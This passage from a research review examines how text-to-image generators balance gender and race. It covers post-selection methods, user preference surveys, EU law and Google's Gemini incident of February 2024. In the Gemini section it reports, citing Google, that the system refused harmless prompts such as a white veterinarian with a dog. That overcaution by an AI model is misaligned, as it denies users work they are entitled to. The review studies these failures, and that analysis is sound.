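Rewriting the prompts reduced racial variety in the three generators that started with the most and increased it in the other four. *KG-FairDiff* suggests that some generators' built-in diversity measures conflict with the demographic words in the new prompts. Another likely reason for the reduction is that a single prompt is a poor way to specify a demographic mix. In the paper's example, the rewrite added "male" and "middle-aged", so every image made from it should show a middle-aged man. GPT-4o's score wouldn't reflect this because it rates the prompt's wording, not the images.

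### Generating extra images and choosing among them

A user can also leave the generator unchanged, make more images than needed and keep a selection that fits the target. This works even with closed models, whose internals users can't see or change. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, work out how to do this while generating as few images as possible.

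Suppose a user wants ten images of doctors, with a target of 50% women. The exact version of the method first draws ten genders at random from the target, like ten coin tosses. It then generates images and labels the gender in each one until it has enough of each to match the draw, returns those and discards the rest.

If the coin tosses result in five women out of ten images, and the generator draws women 6% of the time, as SDXL did for doctors, each woman takes 1/0.06, or 16.7, images on average, so five take about 83. The total varies a lot and would exceed 130 about one time in ten. These images almost always include more than enough men, so the generator makes about 8.3 images on average for each one kept.

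For a single returned image, Jiang and colleagues prove that the average cost of their method is

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *q*<sub>*i*</sub>/*p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the target share of group *i*, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the generator's own frequency, and the sum covers all groups with a target above zero. No method that meets the target exactly can do better without knowing the generator's frequencies in advance. In the example, the cost is 0.5/0.06 + 0.5/0.94, or about 8.9 images. If the generator never draws a group that the user wants, the cost is infinite.

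In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues requested headshots of healthcare workers, with equal shares of 16 groups that combined two genders, two age ranges and four races. GPT-5.5 labelled the images. With a plain prompt, HiDream-O1-Image, an open model from 2026, produced only three of the 16 groups in 1,000 images, all of them young women. When the prompt told the generator to choose a group at random, it produced five groups, again all women. A group absent from 1,000 images probably has a true frequency below 0.3%, so a user would need more than 300 attempts on average to get one picture of it.

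The team therefore named a group in each prompt, as in target-based prompting, and then selected from the results. HiDream now produced all 16 groups, and 97.4% of its images matched the request. To select 50 images that followed the target very closely, the team had to generate about 3.1 images for each one kept with HiDream and Qwen-Image-2512, and about 5.1 with Flux-2-dev.

Much of this extra generation is needed because the generator's frequencies are unknown. If a generator already matched the target, its first 50 images would be enough. But the method can't rely on this, so it keeps generating until it has the particular selection it drew in advance.

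Versions that generate fewer images stop at a preset number, or once the available images allow a close enough match. In a simulation with eight groups, the rarest group made up 3% of images and had a target of 14%, so an exact match would require generating at least 4.7 images for each one kept. With about two generated for each one kept, the KL divergence from the target, measured per image, fell from 0.19 to below 0.05.

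Group photos were much harder. Each picture had to show three adults in a medical setting, in one of eight allowed combinations of gender, race and age. For example, a prompt might ask for two women and one man, two of them young and one older, with one white, one Black and one Asian person. HiDream produced the requested combination in only 21.9% of images. Another 40.5% showed a different allowed combination and could still be selected, but the rest were unusable. A close match to equal shares took about 12 generated images per image kept, or roughly 590 images for a final set of 50. Splitting the prompt alone would have worked poorly here, because the generator so often failed to produce the requested combination.

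Since the method draws the target groups at random, a set of ten doctors won't always include exactly five women. A user might prefer exact numbers for a brochure, but they can mislead in other uses. For example, Jiang and colleagues estimated how often face recognition software mistakes two different people for the same person. For HiDream's headshots, the correct rate for independent draws from the target was 6.4%. Randomly drawn sets gave 6.1%, while sets with nearly equal numbers from all 16 groups gave 4.7% because they contained fewer pairs from the same group, which are the most easily confused.

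Selection also magnifies labelling mistakes when a group is rare. Suppose 6% of images show women and a classifier labels 95% of women and 95% of men correctly. Of 1,000 images, it would label 104 as women, but 47 of those would show men. A set split evenly by label would then contain only about 28% women. Jiang and colleagues propose adjusting the target to allow for such errors. In this case, 91% of the images in the set would need the label "woman" for the true split to be even. As with the correction for audits, the user has to know the classifier's error rates.

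### When a user wants one picture

A declared target describes the demographic mix across many images, but many users want only one image. A single portrait can't be 70% male, so the system has to use the target shares to choose which group to depict.

Nizam and Davis's rule rounds each group's share to a whole number of images. With 50 images, this is better than leaving the numbers to chance. With one image and a target of 70% men, men's share rounds to one image and women's to zero. A system that applied the rule separately to each such request would specify a man every time. To avoid this, it could choose the group at random or keep a running count across requests.

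*DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that generates five Stable Diffusion images and displays their mix of apparent gender, race and age. Users can then request equal shares, the mix of the American population or specific groups, or move a slider between the model's own mix and equal shares. The tool draws a gender, a race and an age at random for each image and steers the image toward them. Because the draws are random, a small batch can miss the requested mix, as in the earlier example of four doctors.

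Several of the 18 people who tried the tool noticed that the images didn't match the mix they had chosen, and one suggested using a fixed number of images for each group instead of drawing at random. The steering also failed at times and reduced image quality.

Even when a generated set matches the target mix exactly, the images other people see may not. Eleven of the 18 participants described generating many images and narrowing them down to one. If users started with sets split evenly between men and women but kept a picture of a man 80% of the time, only 20% of the pictures they used would show women.

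### How individual choices add up

Suppose 80% of users set a target of 10% women for pictures of chief executives, and the other 20% choose an even split. If everyone generates and publishes the same number of pictures, the share of women that the public sees is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

Every user gets exactly the mix they declared, so an audit comparing each user's images with their target would find no errors. But someone who thinks the public should see equal numbers of men and women would still object to the result. The minority of users couldn't fix this by changing their own targets, because even if they all asked for 100% women, the overall share of women would rise only to 28%.

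The total also depends on how much each person uses the system. If the users who chose an even split made three times as many pictures as the others, women would make up 27% of the total. What the public sees also depends on how widely each picture is viewed, since one picture in a national advertising campaign may reach more people than thousands in private slide decks.

A setting that few people use has little effect on the overall demographic mix unless the default also changes. If 5% of users chose an even split of women and men and everyone else kept a default that produced 6% women, the overall share of women would be about 8%.

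### Targets that exclude a group

With Jiang and colleagues' method, a user can also set a group's share to zero, and the researchers take no position on which targets are desirable. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could use their system to enforce exclusionary preferences.

Preventing users from setting any group's share to zero would also block reasonable requests. One participant in De Simone and colleagues' study, an aspiring chief executive who grew up in Kenya, had struggled to make pictures of people with darker skin. He used the tool to show only Black women as the heads of technology startups. A designer wanted pictures of Black and Southeast Asian children because children from those groups would be in the audience for a presentation. A ban would also be easy to evade, since anyone can type "a white male doctor" into the prompt.

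The tool's slider is a milder restriction. It moves only from the model's own mix toward equal shares, so users can't use it to make a majority larger. But it also rules out both of those requests, and it can preserve an existing exclusion. The tool estimates the model's mix from five images. If a model draws women 6% of the time, there is a 73% chance that all five images show men, in which case the slider would start at zero women.

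De Simone and colleagues therefore also gave users unrestricted control. They suggest that future tools use automatic prompts to widen the mix and block explicitly harmful edits, depending on what the user asks for. Considering the request seems more sensible than judging the target alone. A set of Black chief executives and a set of Black criminals have the same racial target, but only the second repeats a demeaning stereotype.

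It should also matter whose pictures the target affects. A person who excludes a group from their own slides could have done the same with an ordinary prompt, so a visible notice may be enough. If a stock-photo company excluded a group from every picture it sold, it would be deciding for customers who might never learn of the setting. The case is stronger for refusing that target, or at least for requiring the company to publish it.

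Targets that include every group can also be misleading. One participant worried that brands would generate images of diverse models for their advertising without hiring a more diverse workforce, which a rule against setting any group's share to zero would not prevent.

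## What mix do users want, and should that settle the default?

If most users never change the settings, the default determines most of the pictures a generator makes. One way to choose the default is to ask people what they want. Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans which gender mix they found appropriate in AI-generated pictures and concluded that people want the pictures to match reality as they perceive it.

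### What the participants chose

The sample was representative of the United States in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first answered 15 questions such as "How many out of 10 firefighters are men?" Six covered the categories in the experiment: CEO, firefighter, nurse, kindergartner, thief and terrorist. The other nine, on topics such as depression, hid the purpose of the study. Participants thought that 79% of kindergartners were women, so most probably took the word to mean a kindergarten teacher, although in American English it usually means a child.

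Each participant then judged one randomly chosen category. They looked at 11 images of ten people each, ranging from zero women to ten, and said which mix was appropriate.

In all six categories, the average answer leaned toward the gender that participants believed was more common. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, it didn't differ significantly from their beliefs about the real mix. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, it fell between their beliefs and an even split.

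Individual answers varied a lot:

- 26% chose exactly the mix that they had earlier given as real, which corresponds to a proportional target.
- 5% chose an even split.
- 12% chose a majority of the gender they believed was less common, which corresponds to substantive equality.
- 14% chose ten people of the more common gender, although they didn't believe the real category was that uniform.

Richter and colleagues suggest that the last group wanted typical examples instead of a realistic mix. They also argue that 26% understates support for proportional pictures. About half of the participants chose the same majority gender as in their earlier answer but a different number of people, and two thirds of these were off by one person in ten. After 15 questions, some had probably forgotten their earlier answer. If everyone who was off by one person was trying to match it, support for proportional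 pictures would be about 60%.

Male and female participants gave similar answers. Both groups wanted about 14 percentage points more women among CEOs than they believed there were. For nurses, male participants wanted 9 points more men than they believed there were, and female participants wanted 12 points more.

Scores on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes made little difference either. Richter and colleagues divided the sample at the median score, and in both halves the average answer differed from an even split in every category. But the more sexist half averaged only 33 on a scale from 8 to 56, close to the midpoint, so the study compared people with low and moderate scores. We can learn little from it about strongly sexist people.

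### Did they really ask for reality?

The results for CEOs don't fit the conclusion well. The table regroups the published answers by whether participants wanted more or less of the rarer gender than they believed existed. The rows don't add up to 100% because Richter and colleagues left out people who thought the real split was even or who named the wrong gender as the majority.

| Category | Wanted more of the rarer gender | Wanted the mix they believed was real | Wanted less of the rarer gender |
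|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 64% | 18% | 12% |
| Nurse | 50% | 26% | 18% |
| Terrorist | 39% | 24% | 32% |
| Kindergartner | 32% | 30% | 33% |
| Thief | 30% | 26% | 31% |
| Firefighter | 28% | 32% | 37% |

Nearly two thirds of participants asked about CEOs wanted more women than they believed there were. Forgetting can't explain this, because it should cause errors in both directions. Most of these participants still chose a male majority, so they wanted a compromise between the mix they believed was real and an equal one. For thieves and kindergartners, choices differed from beliefs about equally often in each direction, as we would expect from forgetting or indifference.

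A regression supports the same reading. After adjusting for the type of category, respondents who believed the share of men was ten points higher wanted a share only about 4.5 points higher in the pictures. If everyone had repeated their belief as their preference, the difference would be ten points. Either faulty memory or a real wish for compromise would reduce it.

Support for substantive equality may be even lower than 12%. Among participants asked about thieves, 12% wanted mostly women, as did 13% of those asked about terrorists. They were presumably not trying to help women into these roles, so some of the answers favoring mostly women probably reflect carelessness or misunderstanding. The figure for CEOs was only slightly higher, at 16%.

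Participants' beliefs also differed from recorded statistics. They thought that 20% of CEOs were women, while Richter and colleagues cite about 10% for the Fortune 500. On average, participants considered a mix of about 34% women appropriate. A 50/50 default would be about 16 points from that answer, while a default copied from this year's Fortune 500 figure of 11% would be about 23 points away. The official figure for the broader category of chief executives and legislators, 30% women, is only about 4 points away. For nurses, the average answer was about two thirds women, which is also closer to an even split than to the recorded 87%. A developer who copied official figures because "users prefer reality" could therefore end up further from what these users said they wanted than one who chose an even split.

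Participants also gave different estimates of the actual share of men among CEOs, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so no single default could match everyone's perception.

The design limits what we can conclude about defaults. Participants judged single pictures of ten people, but most of the debate concerns pictures of one person, generated over many runs. Someone might want a mixed group in a team photo and have no view about the overall mix in other people's portraits. Participants also stated their beliefs before judging the pictures, using the same ten-point scale for both. This may have encouraged them to treat "appropriate" as "accurate", despite the distracting questions. Asking half of them to judge the pictures first would test this.

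### Other evidence about preferences

In image search, too, people often favour pictures that fit their expectations. Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, studied Google results for 45 occupations in 2013. When American participants chose the best picture for an occupation, they tended to pick someone of the gender they associated with it, even after the researchers adjusted for picture quality. Participants didn't favour men or women overall.

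In interviews for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants said they wanted diverse pictures but often preferred familiar, stereotypical ones. Before seeing any pictures, they rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity when describing what they expected, yet one was disappointed that the pictures of "a beautiful person" included no men. This suggests people may start to care about the mix only when they see a whole set of pictures.

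Studies of particular communities have found more dissatisfaction with current pictures, but their questions were different. The Montreal participants in LIVS chose diversity as one of their criteria for public spaces, and disabled participants in another study criticised the lack of variety in pictures of disabled people. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) collected rankings and comments on Stable Diffusion images from 133 people of various genders and nationalities, and sorted the comments by themes including feeling represented and feeling erased. Someone can feel erased without having a particular percentage in mind, so these studies don't contradict Richter and colleagues, but they do show that developers should ask about more than a preferred average.

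The 11-image experiment seems to have no equivalent for race, or for gender outside the United States, and we can't assume that its gender results carry over. A compromise between real proportions and equal ones is easy to imagine for two genders of nearly equal size. For a racial group that makes up 2% of a population, a proportional default would leave the group out of 92% of sets of four portraits. Members of that group might object to this much more than the average participant would.

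### Do pictures shape what people want?

If people want pictures to match their beliefs, and pictures help form those beliefs, a survey of preferences partly measures the effects of earlier pictures. Several experiments have tested whether pictures change beliefs.

The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) describes a study in which Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they showed the same people manipulated search results and asked again. The search results shifted the estimates by about 7% on average, a small but statistically significant effect.

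In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans look up 22 occupations each, using either Google Images or Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples. All participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 to 1. The associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the others, or 3% of the scale's length. A test of unconscious associations also found stronger associations in the image group, which still showed more unconscious bias than the control group three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues call the results on unconscious bias only suggestive because such tests are less stable.

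Effects can be much larger when people know little about an occupation. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans supposed search results for four obscure trades, including peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Some sets contained nine men for every woman, and others were evenly split. Participants named a woman as the more likely member of the trade in 31% of answers after a male-heavy set and 58% after an even set. They then chose between a male and a female job candidate, and picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after an even set than after a male-heavy one. In a later experiment, sets with 70% women made people more likely to expect women to be hired.

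These large effects are probably close to an upper limit, since participants made their hypothetical hiring decisions immediately and with almost no other information, whereas most people already know something about doctors and nurses.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. The faces were of white, Asian and Black men and women. Participants then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds; 85% of the pictures showed white men. Afterwards, the share of their choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was about 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

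In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed Americans six generated faces and asked them to estimate a percentage, such as the share of accountants who are men. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw three men and three women gave lower estimates, and those who saw six men gave higher ones. For the share of white people in an occupation, seeing one face from each of six races lowered estimates, but seeing six white faces had no significant effect. Telling people that the pictures were AI-generated made no difference.

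AlDahoul and colleagues count a lower estimate as less biased, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. If most people in an occupation are men, a balanced set of images could make viewers underestimate the imbalance.

All these experiments measure beliefs about who does a job, and none tests whether pictures change the mix that people find appropriate. Inferring that they do relies on Richter and colleagues' finding that beliefs and preferences are associated. Richter and colleagues list feedback between pictures and expectations as a question for future research.

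Suppose that each year people's estimates move a tenth of the way toward the share shown in the pictures they see. If they start by believing that 20% of CEOs are women and see pictures with only 5%, their estimate will fall to about 10% in ten years. If the developer then surveyed them, their support for a mix would partly reflect the developer's own pictures. Matching the pictures to people's beliefs would also be a problem, because the pictures would confirm those beliefs even if the real share had changed.

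The example exaggerates the likely effect because people also learn from colleagues, news and daily life. Kay and colleagues found that real differences between occupations accounted for 72% of the variation in participants' estimates, so pictures probably shift people's beliefs but don't determine them.

This influence is a reason not to treat preferences as independent evidence for a default. It doesn't favour any particular alternative, because a balanced or female-majority default would influence people too.

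### The case for each default

Richter and colleagues state that their results don't settle what is ethical. A user's preference is good evidence of what that user will find useful. But pictures also affect people who see them without asking for them, and people in the groups shown or left out. Each possible default gives weight to something different.

Supporters of a uniform default think that no group should count as the standard person. If "a person" almost always produces a man, women have to add a word to the prompt to see themselves. This argument is strongest for prompts that have nothing to do with gender and weaker for occupations. *Blaming the biased bot?*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, points out that almost any model would be biased if every departure from 50/50 counted as bias. Allowing some tolerance around the target would solve that problem. The worry that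 balanced pictures hide inequality is harder to answer. Someone who sees as many female as male CEOs may conclude that women no longer face barriers, and the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues makes this effect on beliefs plausible.

A proportional default is meant to depict groups accurately, which can also help disadvantaged groups. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) cites a newspaper's test in which SDXL showed only non-white people for a prompt about someone receiving social services. Yet 63% of American food stamp recipients were white. Correcting this would remove a demeaning stereotype without appealing to ideals of equality. According to bidt, a German research institute, researchers disagree about what counts as bias but generally accept that greatly exaggerating a difference between groups does.

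Critics reply that accurate proportions can result from exclusion. If employers kept women out of a profession, a faithful generator would keep showing the result and might discourage women from applying. Defenders of accurate proportions can say that the remedy is to change hiring, not the pictures. But in the experiment with obscure trades, pictures affected whom people chose to hire, which suggests that hiring and pictures aren't fully separate.

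Viewers draw conclusions about real occupations from sets of pictures, so accuracy is relevant even though a single picture of an imaginary CEO makes no factual claim and so can't be inaccurate.

The substantive-equality case for over-representing a group resembles the case for affirmative action. Richter and colleagues mention the philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson, who defended that policy as compensation for exclusion, and Thomas Nagel, who argued that it could serve the common good without injustice. Pictures are an easy way to counter a stereotype, and a man doesn't lose a job when a generator draws a woman.

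That last point also weakens the case, since a picture doesn't compensate anyone who lost a job. Over-representation also needs an end date and a list of groups that qualify, and few participants wanted it. Richter and colleagues warn that trying to educate users this way could provoke a backlash, citing the reaction to Google's Gemini, though their experiment didn't test this. The objection about hiding inequality applies to over-representation even more than to a uniform default.

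Letting users choose the mix respects their autonomy and avoids imposing one answer on people who disagree. It works best when users know what they want and the pictures affect few others. But a system still needs a default mix for people who don't choose, and individual choices can add up to a public mix that many people would reject. A simple menu can also make it unclear what an option changes. In an example from De Simone and colleagues, a user who wanted pictures of children selected equal representation to vary gender and race, but the tool equalised age as well.

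User choice is therefore a good addition to a default but can't replace one. Richter and colleagues accept that designers may put ideals ahead of users' preferences, as long as they state their value judgements openly.

### Discrimination that appears only in aggregate

Some people might have a legal claim to a different default, regardless of what most users prefer. Hacker and colleagues examine this question under EU law. They distinguish demeaning content, such as a racial insult, which can do harm in a single output, from inadequate representation, which appears only across many outputs.

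EU law generally forbids treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity. It also forbids neutral-looking practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Intent is irrelevant, so a developer couldn't defend skewed outputs by saying the skew came from the training data.

Showing a disadvantage is difficult. A woman who sees 20 pictures of male CEOs hasn't lost a job or been refused a loan. She would have to connect the pictures to such a harm, and Hacker and colleagues think this connection will often be hard to prove and may be too weak. The hiring experiment supports a general link between pictures and decisions, but it couldn't show that a generator caused a particular rejection.

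Under harassment law, conduct must violate someone's dignity and create a hostile or degrading environment, but the person need not have lost a job or loan. A skewed set of otherwise respectful pictures usually won't meet that standard.

A German case about language shows how a court might respond. A female customer objected to her bank's use of masculine nouns for all customers. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court ruled that this didn't disadvantage her, partly because most people still understood the nouns to include women. Hacker and colleagues note that the result could differ if ordinary usage changes.

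They want the law to recognise intangible harms, and they draw on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US Supreme Court decision against racial segregation in public schools. The court held that separate schools were unequal even if their buildings and teachers were equally good, because separation itself made Black children feel inferior. By the same logic, a generator could wrong a group by repeatedly signalling that its designers hadn't considered that group, even if everyone could use the product.

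Hacker and colleagues stress that they aren't equating the two harms. The analogy is also limited because segregation was a deliberate state policy imposed on identifiable children, while a generator's skew is often unplanned, with small effects on many viewers. The case shows that the law can recognise an intangible harm, but not how severe a skew must be to count as one.

They also don't want courts to punish every imbalance. They consider it impractical to represent every protected group equally in every context, and they think compulsory inclusive content would raise serious free-speech problems. They would instead extend the EU's AI Act to require developers of all general-purpose models to assess and reduce biased output. In a thesis on the Act, Deman (2026) argues that it treats bias as a technical matter of product safety and leaves the legal assessment of discrimination to existing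 law. If so, the change would require developers to look for skews without deciding which ones are unlawful.

Hacker and colleagues propose a "corridor of permissible output" for the default. Businesses that use a model could choose how inclusive its output should be, but could not go below a legal minimum. This would protect people who never change the settings while leaving room for different preferences.

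The minimum would still require a target. Hacker and colleagues list equal numbers, real-world proportions, a desired quota and random selection as possible standards, and note that some of these conflict. They favour a more equitable mix over copying existing statistics, but leave the choice open and say it may differ between countries such as the United States, India and Mozambique.

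## What happens when balance overrides the prompt or the facts?

A default mix of groups makes sense only for prompts that leave open who the person is. Many prompts state or imply this, and a rule that spreads images evenly across groups can then contradict the user's request or the historical record. This failure became widely known in February 2024 through Google's Gemini chatbot.

### Three kinds of prompt

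In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) distinguishes open prompts from prompts for a specific type of person and prompts set in a particular culture or period.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What settles the group | Can one picture show the wrong group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Someone walking a dog" | Nothing | No |
| Stated | "A Black teacher in a classroom" | The wording | Yes |
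| Fixed by context | "The Founding Fathers" | History | Yes |

For an open prompt, only the frequencies over many images can be wrong. When the prompt or the facts determine who should appear, a single image can be wrong, so auditors can measure error rates, as they can for blurry photos.

Suppose a product adds one of two genders and one of five races at random to every prompt about a person, with equal probabilities. Its pictures of doctors would match a uniform target, but the Founding Fathers of the United States were all white men, so only one portrait in ten would be right, and only one in 10,000 pictures of four of them. When a prompt fixes one of *K* equally likely groups, the rule is wrong 1 − 1/*K* of the time, so adding groups makes it more inclusive for open prompts but less accurate for prompts that specify a group.

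A product that balances only open prompts has to recognise them first, and it's often unclear which prompts are open. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) treat a group as fixed if it is implied by the word ("actress"), settled by a rule (only baptised men can become pope), or settled by the historical record. They label "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office. That suits a history book, but someone illustrating a novel might be happy with a female president. *FairImagen* (2025), a paper on a balancing method, tests roles that it treats as historically tied to one gender and uses a blacksmith as an example. But women work as blacksmiths today, and the word doesn't specify a period.

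### Gemini in February 2024

Google launched image generation in Gemini at the start of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, people were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini apparently refused to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Friedrich and colleagues also mention images of female popes. Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported, and published Raghavan's explanation the next day.

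Raghavan described two separate failures. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the Viking images. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts, which could explain refusals of prompts that stated an attribute, such as his example of "a white veterinarian with a dog". He said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

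Raghavan didn't describe the tuning, so his account doesn't show whether Google had retrained the model, rewritten users' prompts or both. People also disagreed about Google's motive. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in the company's culture, while others saw a well-meant but flawed attempt at variety. Either motive fits the technical explanation that a rule for open prompts also affected more specific ones.

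The errors were also unusually easy to notice. It takes many images to show that a model draws too few female doctors, but one picture of a Black Nazi soldier is enough to show an error. A product with a very low error rate on historical prompts could therefore still embarrass its developer. If it received 10,000 such prompts a day and handled 99% of them correctly, it would produce 100 wrong pictures every day.

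Google later let Gemini generate images of people again with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Google still didn't allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any depictions of minors. The announcement doesn't explain how Gemini now distinguishes the three kinds of prompt.

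### How much accuracy diversity instructions cost

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu et al., 2024) measured this problem on DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, both now old models. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender, and each pairs a historical event with a group of participants. GPT-4o proposed the events, and a program searched Wikipedia for evidence about who took part. GPT-4o then used this evidence to label which racial or gender groups were present and which was the largest. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

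Wan and colleagues first asked each model for a picture of the participants, then repeated the request with a diversity instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". A classifier labelled every face. They scored each picture on whether it correctly included or omitted each of seven racial categories.

The score is lenient. If all the real participants were white, a picture showing only Black people would score 71%, because it would be wrong about two categories and right about the other five. DALL·E 3 still averaged only 65% without any diversity instruction. The table gives its results for race with one of the two instructions the team tested. The last column converts the published diversity measure into a number of groups.

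| Instruction to DALL·E 3 | Categories correct | Racial groups shown beyond those really present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Diversity, after step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| Diversity, with facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| Diversity, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

Classifier errors probably inflate the number of extra groups in every row. If the classifier were 77% accurate, as Jung and colleagues found for seven races, a picture of five white people would have a 73% chance of at least one wrong label, and each different wrong label adds a group. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the counts themselves. The diversity instruction added about 0.7 of a group per picture and lowered accuracy by eight percentage points, compared with five points in Stable Diffusion.

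The paper's headline figure is that diversity instructions increased the gap between depicted and real diversity by 182%. This is the average of four increases for DALL·E 3, which were 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are large partly because the original gap was tiny. One set of gender results is also identical to the last digit for both models, which suggests a copying error. The race results are safer to rely on.

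Greater diversity didn't always reduce accuracy. Diversity rose in 54.7% of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases. Some of the original pictures may have shown too few groups, in which case adding one could make them more accurate.

The proposed remedy, fact-augmented intervention, has a language model establish who took part before it writes the image prompt. The model either recalls the facts or reads relevant Wikipedia passages. Asking it to think step by step was less reliable. In some cases the model correctly worked out that only men had taken part, then planned how to add women because the instruction called for diversity.

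With retrieved facts, DALL·E 3 was more accurate than it had been without any diversity instruction. This comparison somewhat favours retrieval, because the retrieval method searched Wikipedia in the same way as the program that helped create the answer key. If Wikipedia or the search was misleading about an event, the retrieved facts and the answer key could contain the same errors.

### Tests of newer models

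Friedrich and colleagues tested nine models in 2025, including DALL·E 3, Imagen 3, several versions of Stable Diffusion and Adobe's Firefly. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 prompts: 20 open ones, 20 that fix gender and 20 that fix race. They generated 100 images per prompt and calculated two scores:

- Precision is the share of depicted groups that belong in the picture. If images of popes include men and women, precision for gender is 50%.
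- Recall is the share of appropriate groups that appear. If all the images of farmers show men, recall for gender is 50%.

Most models had high precision and low recall, so they rarely added inappropriate groups but often left out appropriate ones. Firefly had the best recall and was more likely to add people who didn't fit, yet it ranked first on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model with 100% precision and 50% recall gets an F1 of 67%, while a model with 80% on both gets 80%. The ranking depends on treating a female pope as no worse an error than a missing female farmer, and many Firefly users might disagree with that.

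The benchmark has other weaknesses. Its four racial categories are African, East Asian, Indian and Western, so none suits a sheikha or many desert nomads, though the benchmark includes prompts for both. It also lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts that fix race, and it is unclear why.

Friedrich and colleagues then compared three ways to diversify Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest added a random gender and race to every prompt and often produced people who didn't fit. The other two first had a language model, Llama 3, complete a sentence about the likely gender and descent of the person described, repeated this several times, and took the majority answer. One method used that answer to steer the image, and the other wrote it into the prompt. Rewriting the prompt gave the best precision and recall of all the versions tested, and beat Firefly on both. So a system can produce variety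 on open prompts without losing accuracy on fixed ones, provided it can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

Models can also get history wrong without any diversity instruction. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell to generate 30,000 images of people doing everyday things in ten periods, such as listening to music in the 18th century. The demographic mix often differed from what a language model considered plausible for the period, and some images included obvious anachronisms, such as headphones in the 18th century. The demographic comparison is weaker evidence of error than the anachronisms, because the prompts specified a period but no place. Most people alive in the 18th century lived in Asia, so a plausible mix for the world would differ greatly from one for Europe.

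Some prompts make one racial group more likely without specifying it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares images with census data for prompts that mention an occupation, a place or a surname. It measures the gap by total variation distance, the share of images that would have to change group to match the census. For the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, the distance was below 0.1 in every model. The largest errors were for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. For "a person from Baltimore", Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed far too many white people and too few Black people. For occupations, it over-represented white people by 20%.

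These results show the opposite problem from the Gemini incident, as do Balestri's, in which Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew about 96% white faces. A model can misrepresent a real population with too little variety as well as too much. The results don't show what Google changed, since the models and prompts are different. Equal shares would not make the Baltimore images accurate either, because the city's population isn't evenly divided by race.

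A small test from April 2026 suggests that general instructions to avoid stereotypes still work badly. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes using ChatGPT to make one picture for each of 11 jobs, then another 11 pictures with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The first set had seven men and nine white people. The article counts 11 women in the second set, although it also describes the line cook as a man. Nine of the 11 people in that set had racially ambiguous features, and nine had similar short dark hair. If each picture had an even chance of showing a woman, a set of 11 would include ten or more women less than 1% of the time.

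One likely reason is that ChatGPT made each picture in a separate conversation. If the model has one default version of an unstereotypical person, it will draw roughly that person every time.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI announced its first system-level adjustment in July 2022. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it applied only when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which is closer to a proportional target than a uniform one. It reported that users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, so readers can infer little about the resulting mix from the ratio.

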